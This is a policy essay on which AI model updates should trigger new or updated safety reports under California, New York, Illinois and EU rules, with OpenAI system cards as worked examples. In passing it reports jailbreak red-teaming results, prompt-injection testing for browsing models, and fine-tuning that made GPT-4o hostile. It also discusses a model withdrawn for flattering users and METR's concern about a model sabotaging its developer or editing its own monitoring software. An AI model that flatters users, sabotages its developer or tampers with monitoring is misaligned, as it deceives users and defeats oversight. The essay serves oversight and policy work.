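In California, the developer still has to decide whether a version is new or substantially modified. The copy of the statute in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines twelve terms, but not "substantially modified". It also does not explain what makes a frontier model "new".

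SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to set their own test for substantial modification. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so they do not have to state a test, although they must still publish reports. Those reports need only give a contact mechanism, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

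A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore loosen its test, but doing so secretly would break the law.

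The law is much more precise about which models count as frontier models. Their total training compute, including later training, must exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls below the threshold, but if its developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated version becomes a frontier model. With no earlier frontier model to compare it with, the natural reading is that the updated version is new and needs a report.

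The running total does not help with later updates. If another 10²⁴ FLOP of training made the model much better at cyberattacks, whether it needed a report would depend entirely on how the developer defined a substantial modification.

The legislature knew how much SB 53 left to companies. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written before the bill passed, says that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards for these disclosures". It also notes that lawmakers had removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered.

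Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether outsiders could verify each definition. The mandate does not require it to review "substantially modified", the term outsiders would find hardest to check.

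According to the summary that opens the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an earlier California law requires developers of generative AI to document their training data before releasing a system or a "substantial modification" to one. That law covers a much broader range of systems than SB 53 does, so some updates might need new documentation on training data but no report on catastrophic risk.

### New York and Illinois

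New York's RAISE Act originally did not require developers to publish a report for each model. Lawmakers added a requirement modelled on California's when they amended the act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It has the same trigger as California's and the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

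New York also copied California's solution to the missing definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, developers' frameworks must cover when their models are modified enough to require disclosures. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that an office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the law. Such rules could narrow the differences between companies by giving examples of substantial modifications or requiring developers to test for specific kinds of change.

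Illinois uses the same trigger in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law does not define "substantial". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the core duties begin on January 1, 2028, and closely follow those of California and New York. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Illinois also requires annual independent audits, so an outsider may at least examine how a company applies its own test.

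At one stage, the Illinois bill stated that an unaffiliated person who modified a frontier model could count as its developer, and that the company that originally trained the model would not be responsible for the modified version. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a senator filed in May 2026, proposed deleting both provisions. Without such provisions, responsibility for a modified version depends on the general definition of a frontier developer. California's definition refers to the compute a person has used or intends to use to train the model, which seems to exclude most companies that only fine-tune someone else's model.

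### Leaving the definition open

Developers change their methods faster than legislatures can amend statutes. If a statute had adopted the multiples of effective compute that companies used early on, it would have needed amending once the companies switched to measuring capability. The phrase "substantially modified" can cover reinforcement learning, a new tool or a technique not yet invented.

An open-ended standard can also cover changes that any single measurement would miss. CERRE suggests that regulators consider changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the people responsible for oversight. A developer might loosen a content filter or reduce human review without altering the model's weights or test scores. A compute or capability trigger would not require the developer to report this, but a regulator could still call the change substantial.

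This flexibility allows companies to treat the same update differently. Suppose one developer defines a modification as substantial only when a model reaches a new risk level, while another also includes any gain of at least ten points on a test of cyberattack skills. Both make an update that raises the score from 40% to 55% without reaching a new risk level. Only the second company must publish a report, although both have followed the law. The absence of a report therefore does not show that little has changed.

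Companies also have a financial reason to choose the narrower definition. Ferrario warns that providers of high-risk systems may exploit vague requirements to avoid the cost of reassessment. The incentive is probably weaker in California, because a transparency report is less burdensome than a full conformity assessment, but a report can still delay a launch or reveal an embarrassing result. SB 53 does improve on the situation in 2025, when OpenAI could explain after the fact that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A large developer now has to publish its test, so critics can compare it with what the developer does.

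To make decisions more consistent, Ferrario proposes that providers combine measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a composite score with a few broad levels. Only a fall to a lower level would prompt regulators to consider a new assessment, which would reduce false alarms. However, a composite score can hide an important change, as the overall score did in Kaplan's experiment. Ferrario also lets designers choose the weights for their own context, provided they disclose them. Two companies could therefore still reach different verdicts on the same change, although an auditor could see why.

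CERRE would keep the legal standard open-ended but have regulators publish criteria and lists of changes that do and do not qualify. EU medical device regulators already do this for software, with examples and a flowchart. Worked examples would reduce companies' discretion without tying the law to one measurement, and regulators can revise a list more easily than a statute. In June 2026, CERRE was still awaiting the EU AI Office's guidelines on substantial modification, which concern high-risk systems. CERRE wants the guidelines to also explain how the rules apply to general-purpose systems.

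CERRE argues that routine updates should normally not count as substantial modifications, so that the test does not discourage companies from improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appears, and this recommendation suits them, although the author takes sole responsibility for the content. The paper also suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether several minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, which would add to companies' work. For a frontier model, this would mean comparing the current version with both its immediate predecessor and the version covered by the last full safety report.

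Even a well-defined threshold would leave many smaller changes unreported. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that the AI Act's test is too coarse for people who rely on a system every day. A permitted update can change the answer to a familiar question, and even an expert user may be unable to tell why. A doctor who has learned when to trust a warning may keep trusting it after the system has changed. Notices about every update would overwhelm users, so the paper proposes a separate threshold, lower than the one for a new assessment, for telling affected users about changes that matter to their work.

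## Whether the earlier safety report still holds

Compute rules, capability tests, deployment tests and "substantial modification" are all based on the change a developer has made. A developer could instead check whether the conclusions of its last safety report are still true. The size of the change would then matter only as evidence of whether they are. A long training run that improves a model's poetry may leave every conclusion true, while a small software change that lets the model open web pages can make several of them false.

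This test fits the purpose of a safety report well, because readers rely on the report's conclusions, not on the model staying the same. It also covers events outside the developer's control. If researchers find a reliable way around a model's safeguards a month after release, the report becomes wrong even though the developer has changed nothing. A rule that requires a new report only for a new version would not require the developer to correct it.

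### When the Code of Practice requires an update

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules of this kind. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

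Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the Code must complete a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer therefore sets, in advance, some of the conditions for updating the report.

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

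- One of the conditions the developer listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools and other resources have changed materially or will do so, for instance through post-training or more computation per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
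- New evidence suggests that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, or test methods have greatly improved.

An incident or a better test can make it necessary to update the safety report even if the developer has released nothing new. For example, the report could need an update if a new scaffold greatly raised the model's score on a test of cyberattack skills.

If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the updated report and the underlying risk assessment before it releases the change. When something else makes an update necessary, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it. The developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, so a change can reach users slightly before officials see the report. It can delay this access by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers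 it to be acting in good faith and it immediately submits an interim version with the main justification.

For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. This catches small changes that are not material on their own but add up. The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk identified.

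Each update requires a full risk assessment, but the developer can reuse any part of the earlier one that is "still appropriate". The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable time for preparing, running and analysing most evaluations, and it normally requires outside evaluators as well. If a developer releases models as often as Google does, it could hardly repeat all of this work for each one.

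Most of these rules depend on the word "materially", which the Code does not define. According to the European Commission, the companies that signed the Code have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently.

The Code's requirement to publish safety documents is also weak. Developers must publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they need not do so for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this because it greatly limits outside scrutiny.

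### Similarly safe or safer models

A developer can also rely on the assessment of a different model. It first needs a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025, or have gone through the Code's full assessment with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, a company is assumed to know its own models well enough. A company could therefore use an older model that never had a safety report. GPT-4.1, for example, would meet the date condition.

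The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to suspect one.

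The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. It compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk, but its Model Report must still explain how it met the conditions. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

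This rule suits families of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together (Anthropic's large, medium and small models), shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. Sonnet would then be a natural candidate for the rule if it scored no higher than Opus on the relevant tests.

A model that qualified by comparison with an earlier model probably cannot serve as the reference for the next one, because it skipped parts of the full assessment. If it could, a series of minor gains could lead to a model very different from any the developer had fully tested.

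### How a developer would apply the rules

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into procedures for an imaginary developer. METR does not recommend the framework as ideal practice, and says it does not believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. But the framework shows how the other triggers can fit into the decision about whether the earlier safety report still holds.

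The imaginary developer runs quick, possibly automated tests at set points, including after every doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase, and before giving a model new tools or letting new teams use it. It also tests when a model shows new abilities on benchmarks. None of these events requires a new report by itself, but if the quick tests reveal a material change, the developer runs the full assessment. The doubling of compute is only an example, since METR leaves a blank for the developer to justify its choice of test points.

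The METR framework allows lighter tests, less outside evaluation and simpler reporting for a risk where the new model is similarly safe. The developer still fully assesses every other risk, watches for unexpected behaviour, and records the evidence for each decision in its Model Report.

### Which premise has the update broken?

The question is easier to answer if the old report contains a safety case, which states a conclusion about a system's safety, the premises that support it and the evidence for each premise. A developer might argue that releasing a model does not seriously increase the risk of cyberattacks because:

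1. The model cannot complete attacks that would take a skilled person a full day.
2. It has no connection to outside computers.
3. Filters block most requests for help with an attack.
4. Staff detect and ban people who keep trying.

Training that improves the model's coding casts doubt on the first premise, and giving it a web browser makes the second false. Adding a voice feature affects neither, but it could weaken the third if the developer designed its filters for typed text. Even a price cut could matter if it brought in many more users than the staff could monitor.

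A conclusion can sometimes hold even when one of its premises no longer does. If the developer's argument needs all four premises, losing one means the conclusion no longer follows. If the developer argued that any two would keep the risk acceptable, the conclusion may still hold with a smaller safety margin, and the developer has to decide whether that margin is large enough.

METR's framework uses safety cases for models that could speed up AI research. A model meets the threshold if it succeeds at least half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take human experts eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles researchers' pace. Before using such a model internally, the developer would need a safety case that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities. The developer's board and an outside organisation should approve the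 safety case. An update that let the model edit the company's monitoring software could invalidate the safety case even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

This method depends on a report that explains its reasoning. If a report lists scores without saying which ones the release decision depended on, nobody can tell which changes would undermine that decision. Companies that modify someone else's model have an even harder task. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that they may lack the access or information to identify the risks their changes create.

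### Medicines, aircraft and medical devices

Regulators in other fields have long had to decide which changes need a new assessment, and they usually sort changes by their likely effect on safety. Williams and colleagues use medicines and aircraft as case studies for AI.

| Field | Lighter route | Approval before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines (EU) | Type IA: the company reports the change, often afterwards. Type IB: it notifies the regulator and waits for any objection | Type II: changes that may significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy |
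| Aircraft (US) | Minor change: no appreciable effect on airworthiness | Major change: amended or supplemental type certificate |
| Medical devices (US) | Change within a plan the regulator has already authorised | Change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

For medicines in the EU, a new company address is a minor variation, while a new disease for the drug to treat is a major one. Some changes, such as a different way of giving the drug, go through a procedure close to that for a new medicine. Regulators publish lists of classified changes. Any change not yet classified is normally treated as Type IB, which means the company must notify the regulator and wait before making the change. An AI rule could have a similar default, requiring developers to tell officials about any update not on a list of harmless ones.

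In the United States, a company that makes a major change to another manufacturer's aircraft design, such as converting a passenger jet to carry freight, needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, meet the safety rules. Evidence for the rest of the aircraft carries over. If a change is so extensive that regulators would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the company must apply for a new type certificate.

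The Boeing 737 MAX shows how relying on an earlier safety approval can fail. US regulators approved it as an amendment to a design they had first certified in 1967. During development, Boeing gave flight-control software more power to push the plane's nose down, and official reviews later found that regulators had not fully understood the system. Two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators had a procedure for reassessing the parts affected by a change, but it could work only if they knew which parts those were.

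The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers medical device makers another approach, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it plans, the tests each one must pass, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a tool that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still detects a set share of tumours. The AI Act's exemption for changes foreseen in the initial assessment works similarly.

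The Code of Practice contains a weaker version of this idea. A Model Report must outline how the developer intends to change the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. But the AI Office does not approve these plans, and they do not exempt a developer from updating its report. A full change control plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model than for an X-ray tool, which has a single use and a clear measure of success. Such a plan might work for narrower changes, such as releasing a compressed version that must match the original on a fixed set of safety tests.

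### An update that improves coding and adds browsing

A developer has a complete safety report for a chat model. It then trains the model further on programming tasks and adds a web browser. The table shows how the developer might sort the old report's findings.

| Finding in the old report | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Source and filtering of the original training data | Yes, with a note on the new programming data |
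| Protection of the weights against theft | Yes, unless the model reaches a higher risk level that calls for stronger security |
| Bias in answers given without tools | Probably, after a quick check that the new training has not changed them |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Not without a new test, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals |
| Help with biological weapons | Only for use without the browser; test again with it |
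| Cyberattack skills | No; better coding and internet access both affect them |
| Ability to automate AI research | No; much of that work is programming |
| Effectiveness of filters and monitoring | No; test again on browsing sessions |
| Resistance to prompt injection from web pages | No earlier finding; needs a first test |

Under the Code, the developer would have to complete an updated report before release if these changes were material, and for cyberattacks they almost certainly would be. The updated model could not count as similarly safe for that risk, because browsing creates new ways to cause harm and the model would probably score higher.

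Browsing makes more retesting necessary than the additional training does. If the developer had only improved the model's coding, it could probably have kept the old biology results after a quick check. But with a browser, the model can look up laboratory methods that it never learned.

The developer also cannot fill the gaps by combining separate tests. It might test the new model's coding offline and the old model with a browser, and find both safe. Neither test covers the new model's stronger coding combined with internet access. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that two conclusions can each have good support without supporting a conclusion that combines them. To combine them, an evaluator has to check that they concern the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period, or find separate evidence to bridge the difference. Reynolds cites companies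 that advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because the tools drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found false or unsupported answers to more than 17% of queries.

### Can a developer know without running the tests?

The main objection to sorting findings this way is that it assumes the developer already knows which ones the new training affected, when that is what it needs to find out. The table keeps the bias results because programming practice seems unlikely to affect them. But when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming. A developer judging by the type of training could easily have kept the old findings on everyday conversation.

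Repeating a training method does not guarantee the same result. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) reports on 36 fine-tuning setups, each run 59 times with changes only to the random choices made during training. In one setup, most runs produced a good detector of false answers, but about one in five fell below the required standard and several did little better than guessing. A failed detector may flag nothing, which looks the same as finding no false answers. The models were fairly small and trained for a single task, so the failure rates may not apply to leading models. But the result shows why a safety report on one trained version cannot simply cover the next run.

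Defenders of the test reply that quick screening tests can show where the earlier report may no longer hold, which is why the Code requires them throughout a model's life. For example, if ten of 100 updates invalidate the earlier report, screening might catch nine of them and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. The developer would then run 27 full assessments instead of 100 and miss one update that needed an assessment.

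Screening works best for broad abilities that a short test can measure, and is much worse at ruling out rare failures. If a model completes 59 independent trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time under those conditions. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a model with millions of users, even one failure in 1,000 could mean many harmful conversations a day.

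Quick tests can also understate what a model can do. The Code does not require them to meet its standards for full evaluations, which include serious efforts to draw out a model's best performance. A developer can partly make up for this by setting the screening threshold well below the level that would cause concern. The developer should also include some open-ended conversations in the screening, because a test of coding and cyberattack skills would not have revealed the hostility that Betley and colleagues found. When a model gains a new tool, the old report may contain no result to compare with, so the developer has to run a first full test.

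Screening therefore answers much of the objection, if developers must do it and show the results. A trigger of "reasonable grounds to believe" works poorly when a company has not looked for such grounds. A rule on public safety reports could instead treat the old report as out of date after any change to the model or its tools, unless the developer published its screening results and briefly explained why each main conclusion still held.

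## Documenting only flagship models, or every release

If developers had to publish screening results after every change, every release would come with at least a short document. The opposing view is that developers should write full reports on their most capable models and need not document the rest. OpenAI took this position in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model".

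### The case for reporting only at the frontier

New severe risks usually appear first in the most capable models. If a leading model cannot help someone design a pathogen, a weaker model with the same safeguards probably cannot either, so testing the leading model covers both. The Code of Practice's lighter requirements for similar models rely on much the same reasoning.

Thorough testing also takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is nearly 40,000 words long, including later appendices. Four private firms tried to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One part of OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computation on A100-class AI chips just to run the model under attack. A developer that had to do this for every small model would have less time and computing power to test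 the model most likely to be dangerous.

A duty to publish before every release could also delay improvements. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and it reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) followed 24 days after the update. If OpenAI had waited for the addendum, people in distress would have used the worse version for another three weeks, although a shorter document might have been ready sooner.

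OpenAI uses the same reasoning to decide which tests to run on its cheaper models. It did not test GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-6 models it released in September 2026, for Critical biological capabilities. OpenAI explains that Luna had scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test for the lower High level. The inference is reasonable, but models do not rank in the same order on every test. OpenAI ran four Critical-level biology tests on Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all three stayed below the thresholds. Astra, the flagship, came closest on only one test, while GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, came closest on two, by small margins.

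### How raters choose models

Outside groups that rate AI companies also have limited time, so they have to be selective. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored each company on one flagship model. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit, grade companies rather than individual releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, has a broader test. It counts a model as "notable" if it meets any one of several criteria, such as improving on the best results on a recognised benchmark, being cited often, becoming historically important or gaining many users. A popular model can therefore qualify without being the most capable.

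These rules work for comparing companies or recording the history of AI, but they would be poor criteria for requiring safety reports. Nobody knows on launch day how many citations a model will attract or whether historians will care about it. The choice of flagship is clearer, but if an index scores a company only on its flagship, documenting its other models would not improve its score.

### What a flagship's report leaves out

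A smaller model may be less capable than the flagship but easier to misuse. OpenAI tested the GPT-6 models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts without the extra filters it uses in its products. On the prompts about severe biological harm, Astra resisted 98.2% of attacks, GPT-6 Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. Someone who saw only the flagship's result would overestimate how well Luna resists these attacks. These rates don't measure how useful the models' answers are to an attacker, and Luna's might be less useful.

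Smaller models can also reach more people. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a month after launching the GPT-4.1 family, the company began switching free ChatGPT users to GPT-4.1 mini once they reached their GPT-4o limit. It said that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had gone through standard safety evaluations, and directed readers to its new Safety Evaluations Hub for the results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the hub as a response to claims that the company was not taking safety seriously. OpenAI shares scores there on an ongoing basis, whereas a system card describes safety at launch. The hub gave outsiders some results for GPT-4.1, but scores alone do not explain why a developer considers a model safe to release.

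The frontier also moves quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), about 11,000 words long, described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, its latest fast model for everyday chat. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking on cybersecurity tests. It succeeded in 10 of 13 simulated network attacks, compared with 9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for GPT-5.5 Thinking, the new leading model.

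If "frontier" means close to the best current model, GPT-5.5 Instant might not have needed a report, even though its cyberattack skills had justified a long one in March. A rule based on a fixed level of danger would avoid this problem, but it would soon cover most releases. By September, OpenAI was treating even Luna, the cheapest model in the family, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so a rule based on that level would have required a report for it.

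Even the most capable version of a model may not get its own report. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day but published a card only for Thinking. The blog post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. As far as its authors knew, OpenAI had not tested Pro for safety at all. They traced the practice back to at least o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025.

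OpenAI said the o3 system card covered o3-pro's safety because both used the same underlying model. GPT-5.5 Pro likewise runs the same model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computation in parallel. As with GPT-5, OpenAI generally relies on the ordinary version's safety results, but it tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. A frontier rule would therefore have to specify whether it applies to a model's weights or to the most powerful way a developer offers to run them.

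### A short document with every release

The alternative is to require a document for every release, with its depth depending on how much has changed. Developers could then no longer skip documentation entirely by calling a release experimental or insignificant. Google does something similar with its short model cards, and OpenAI's practice since late 2025 shows in detail how this approach works.

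OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is about 1,300 words long. It refers readers to the original GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which it describes as "largely the same", and gives new results for forbidden content, jailbreaks and image inputs. It covers dangerous capabilities in three sentences, without scores. OpenAI continued to treat the models as High in biology and chemistry, and said that tests of near-final versions showed no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

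The addendum is short but includes unfavourable results. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant. The new model beat the August version on every forbidden-content measure but did slightly worse than the October version on four of them, including mental health and emotional reliance. If OpenAI had compared it with only the August version, readers would have seen no decline in GPT-5.1 Instant.

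OpenAI has since tried other formats. In July 2026, it covered three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in a single card. In August, it updated Sol and Luna in ChatGPT without changing their names or risk ratings, and published a separate report on the updates, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which distinguishes the July and August versions by month. OpenAI tested behaviour at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect how most people use the models, and dangerous capabilities at the highest. This addresses part of the problem in Kaplan's experiment, where changes that appeared with reasoning off did not show up in a test with reasoning on.

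In September, OpenAI added appendices to the Astra card instead of writing separate reports. One covers GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and another covers dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers and browsers. Dots run on Astra, an existing model, so a rule that applied only to new models would not have covered them. The card's change log records corrections, such as new health scores after OpenAI found it had misconfigured the original tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page later listed further addenda, including one for an October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna.

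Between August 6 and September 29, OpenAI published documentation on launch day for the ChatGPT updates, Astra, the two cheaper GPT-6 models and dots. A large company can therefore document releases at this pace, at least if it already has a standard set of tests. A small developer might not be able to do the same, because it would first have to build or buy those tests.

### Two reports on Instant models

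OpenAI published its reports on GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant about two months apart. Both models belong to the same line, but the second report is about six times as long.

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2, 2026 | May 5, 2026 |
| Approximate length | 1,000 words | 6,000 words |
| Main baseline | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| Forbidden content | Tested | Tested |
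| Long conversations about mental health and self-harm | Tested | Tested |
| Answers to health questions | Tested | Tested, with a further test for clinical use |
| Image inputs, jailbreaks and prompt injection | No results | Tested |
| False statements and gender bias | No results | Tested |
| Biology and cyberattack skills | No results | Four biology tests and three cybersecurity tests |
| AI self-improvement | No results | Not tested, with a reason |

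OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) concentrates on ordinary use. It reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content and self-harm, and scored slightly lower on health questions. One of the model's main weaknesses was asking less often for relevant details before referring someone to medical care.

The GPT-5.5 Instant report is longer mainly because the risk rating changed. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in either biology or cybersecurity, so the report covers the tests behind those ratings and the added safeguards. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests at a higher reasoning effort than users would get, to find out what the model could do at its best.

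OpenAI names GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. It had likewise compared GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. Comparing a model with the last one in its line makes sense because users are usually switching from that model. Naming the baseline also saves readers from guessing which model to look up.

But the cybersecurity section compares GPT-5.5 Instant with other models, not with GPT-5.3 Instant, and the March report has no cybersecurity results. Omitting a test from one report can leave the next one without a baseline, and here readers cannot tell whether the Instant line had suddenly improved or had already been just below the High level.

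For forbidden content, by contrast, the May report gives scores for four generations. Each score is the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's rules in deliberately difficult conversations, tested without ChatGPT's additional filters.

| Score by Instant version | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
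| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 |

The score for sexual content involving minors fell with every model. The latest drop, from 0.845 to 0.810, was not statistically significant, so a reader comparing the model only with its predecessor would see no clear change. The score has fallen by more than 0.11 in total since GPT-5.1 Instant, although OpenAI does not test that difference for significance. Reports on flagship models alone would not have shown this decline.

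### Updates with only a release note

OpenAI still does not publish a safety report with every change. Its release notes list updates to Instant models on February 10, March 16 and May 28, 2026, but mention no safety reports for them. These updates mostly changed the models' tone and style. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned by default. It accidentally reduced reasoning time for the Extended setting too, and restored it in February.

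Most changes of this kind are probably harmless, but a developer cannot identify the exceptions from its own description of an update. OpenAI announced improvements to GPT-4o's memory and its ability to solve scientific and technical problems four days before withdrawing the flattering version of the model. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags.

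A rule that covers every release therefore has to define a release. The definition could include any change to a model's weights or standing instructions, and the rule could accept a table of standard test results for minor updates. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub could hold such tables if each row named the exact version and the test date. A table would not reveal problems that the tests did not cover, such as flattery before developers began to measure it, but it would record which version the developer tested.

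### Repeated text

Frequent reports can fill up with standard wording. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August updates describe the training data in almost the same words, without explaining what data was new. The repetition makes the reports longer but does little harm.

An inconsistency in the GPT-5.5 Instant report is more serious. OpenAI writes that "evaluations of final checkpoints" indicate the model has no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement. Later, it says it did not run the self-improvement tests because the model was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The first statement may refer to more general tests, but it appears almost word for word in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, so OpenAI may have copied it. The rating could still be correct, but readers cannot tell from the first statement what evidence supports it.

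OpenAI also repeated a passage about self-harm. In March, it found that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor in prepared tests, while trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses. The company promised to investigate the discrepancy. It repeated the promise in May and again in August, when it reported a statistically significant decline on its self-harm test. It did not say either time what the earlier investigations had found.

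References to earlier reports can also hide gradual changes. OpenAI described GPT-5.1's safeguards as largely the same as GPT-5's, and GPT-5.3 Instant's as largely the same as GPT-5.2 Instant's. Each comparison allows for small differences, which readers may never learn about even if they follow the references back. A rule could let developers refer to earlier reports for unchanged text but require them to list every change.

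Some repetition is useful because standard tests make developers' reports easier to compare. For example, readers can compare four generations of Instant models only because OpenAI ran similar tests and presented the results in the same form. But when the conclusions are standard too, it is harder to know whether anyone has checked them.

### Deciding how deep to go

Requiring a document for every release leaves open how much each document should contain. A developer that would rather publish nothing might publish one uninformative page. OpenAI chose to cover dangerous capabilities in three sentences in the GPT-5.1 addendum and to leave them out of the GPT-5.3 Instant report. Regulators would still need triggers for fuller reports, and the earlier arguments about compute, capability and new tools would apply to those triggers.

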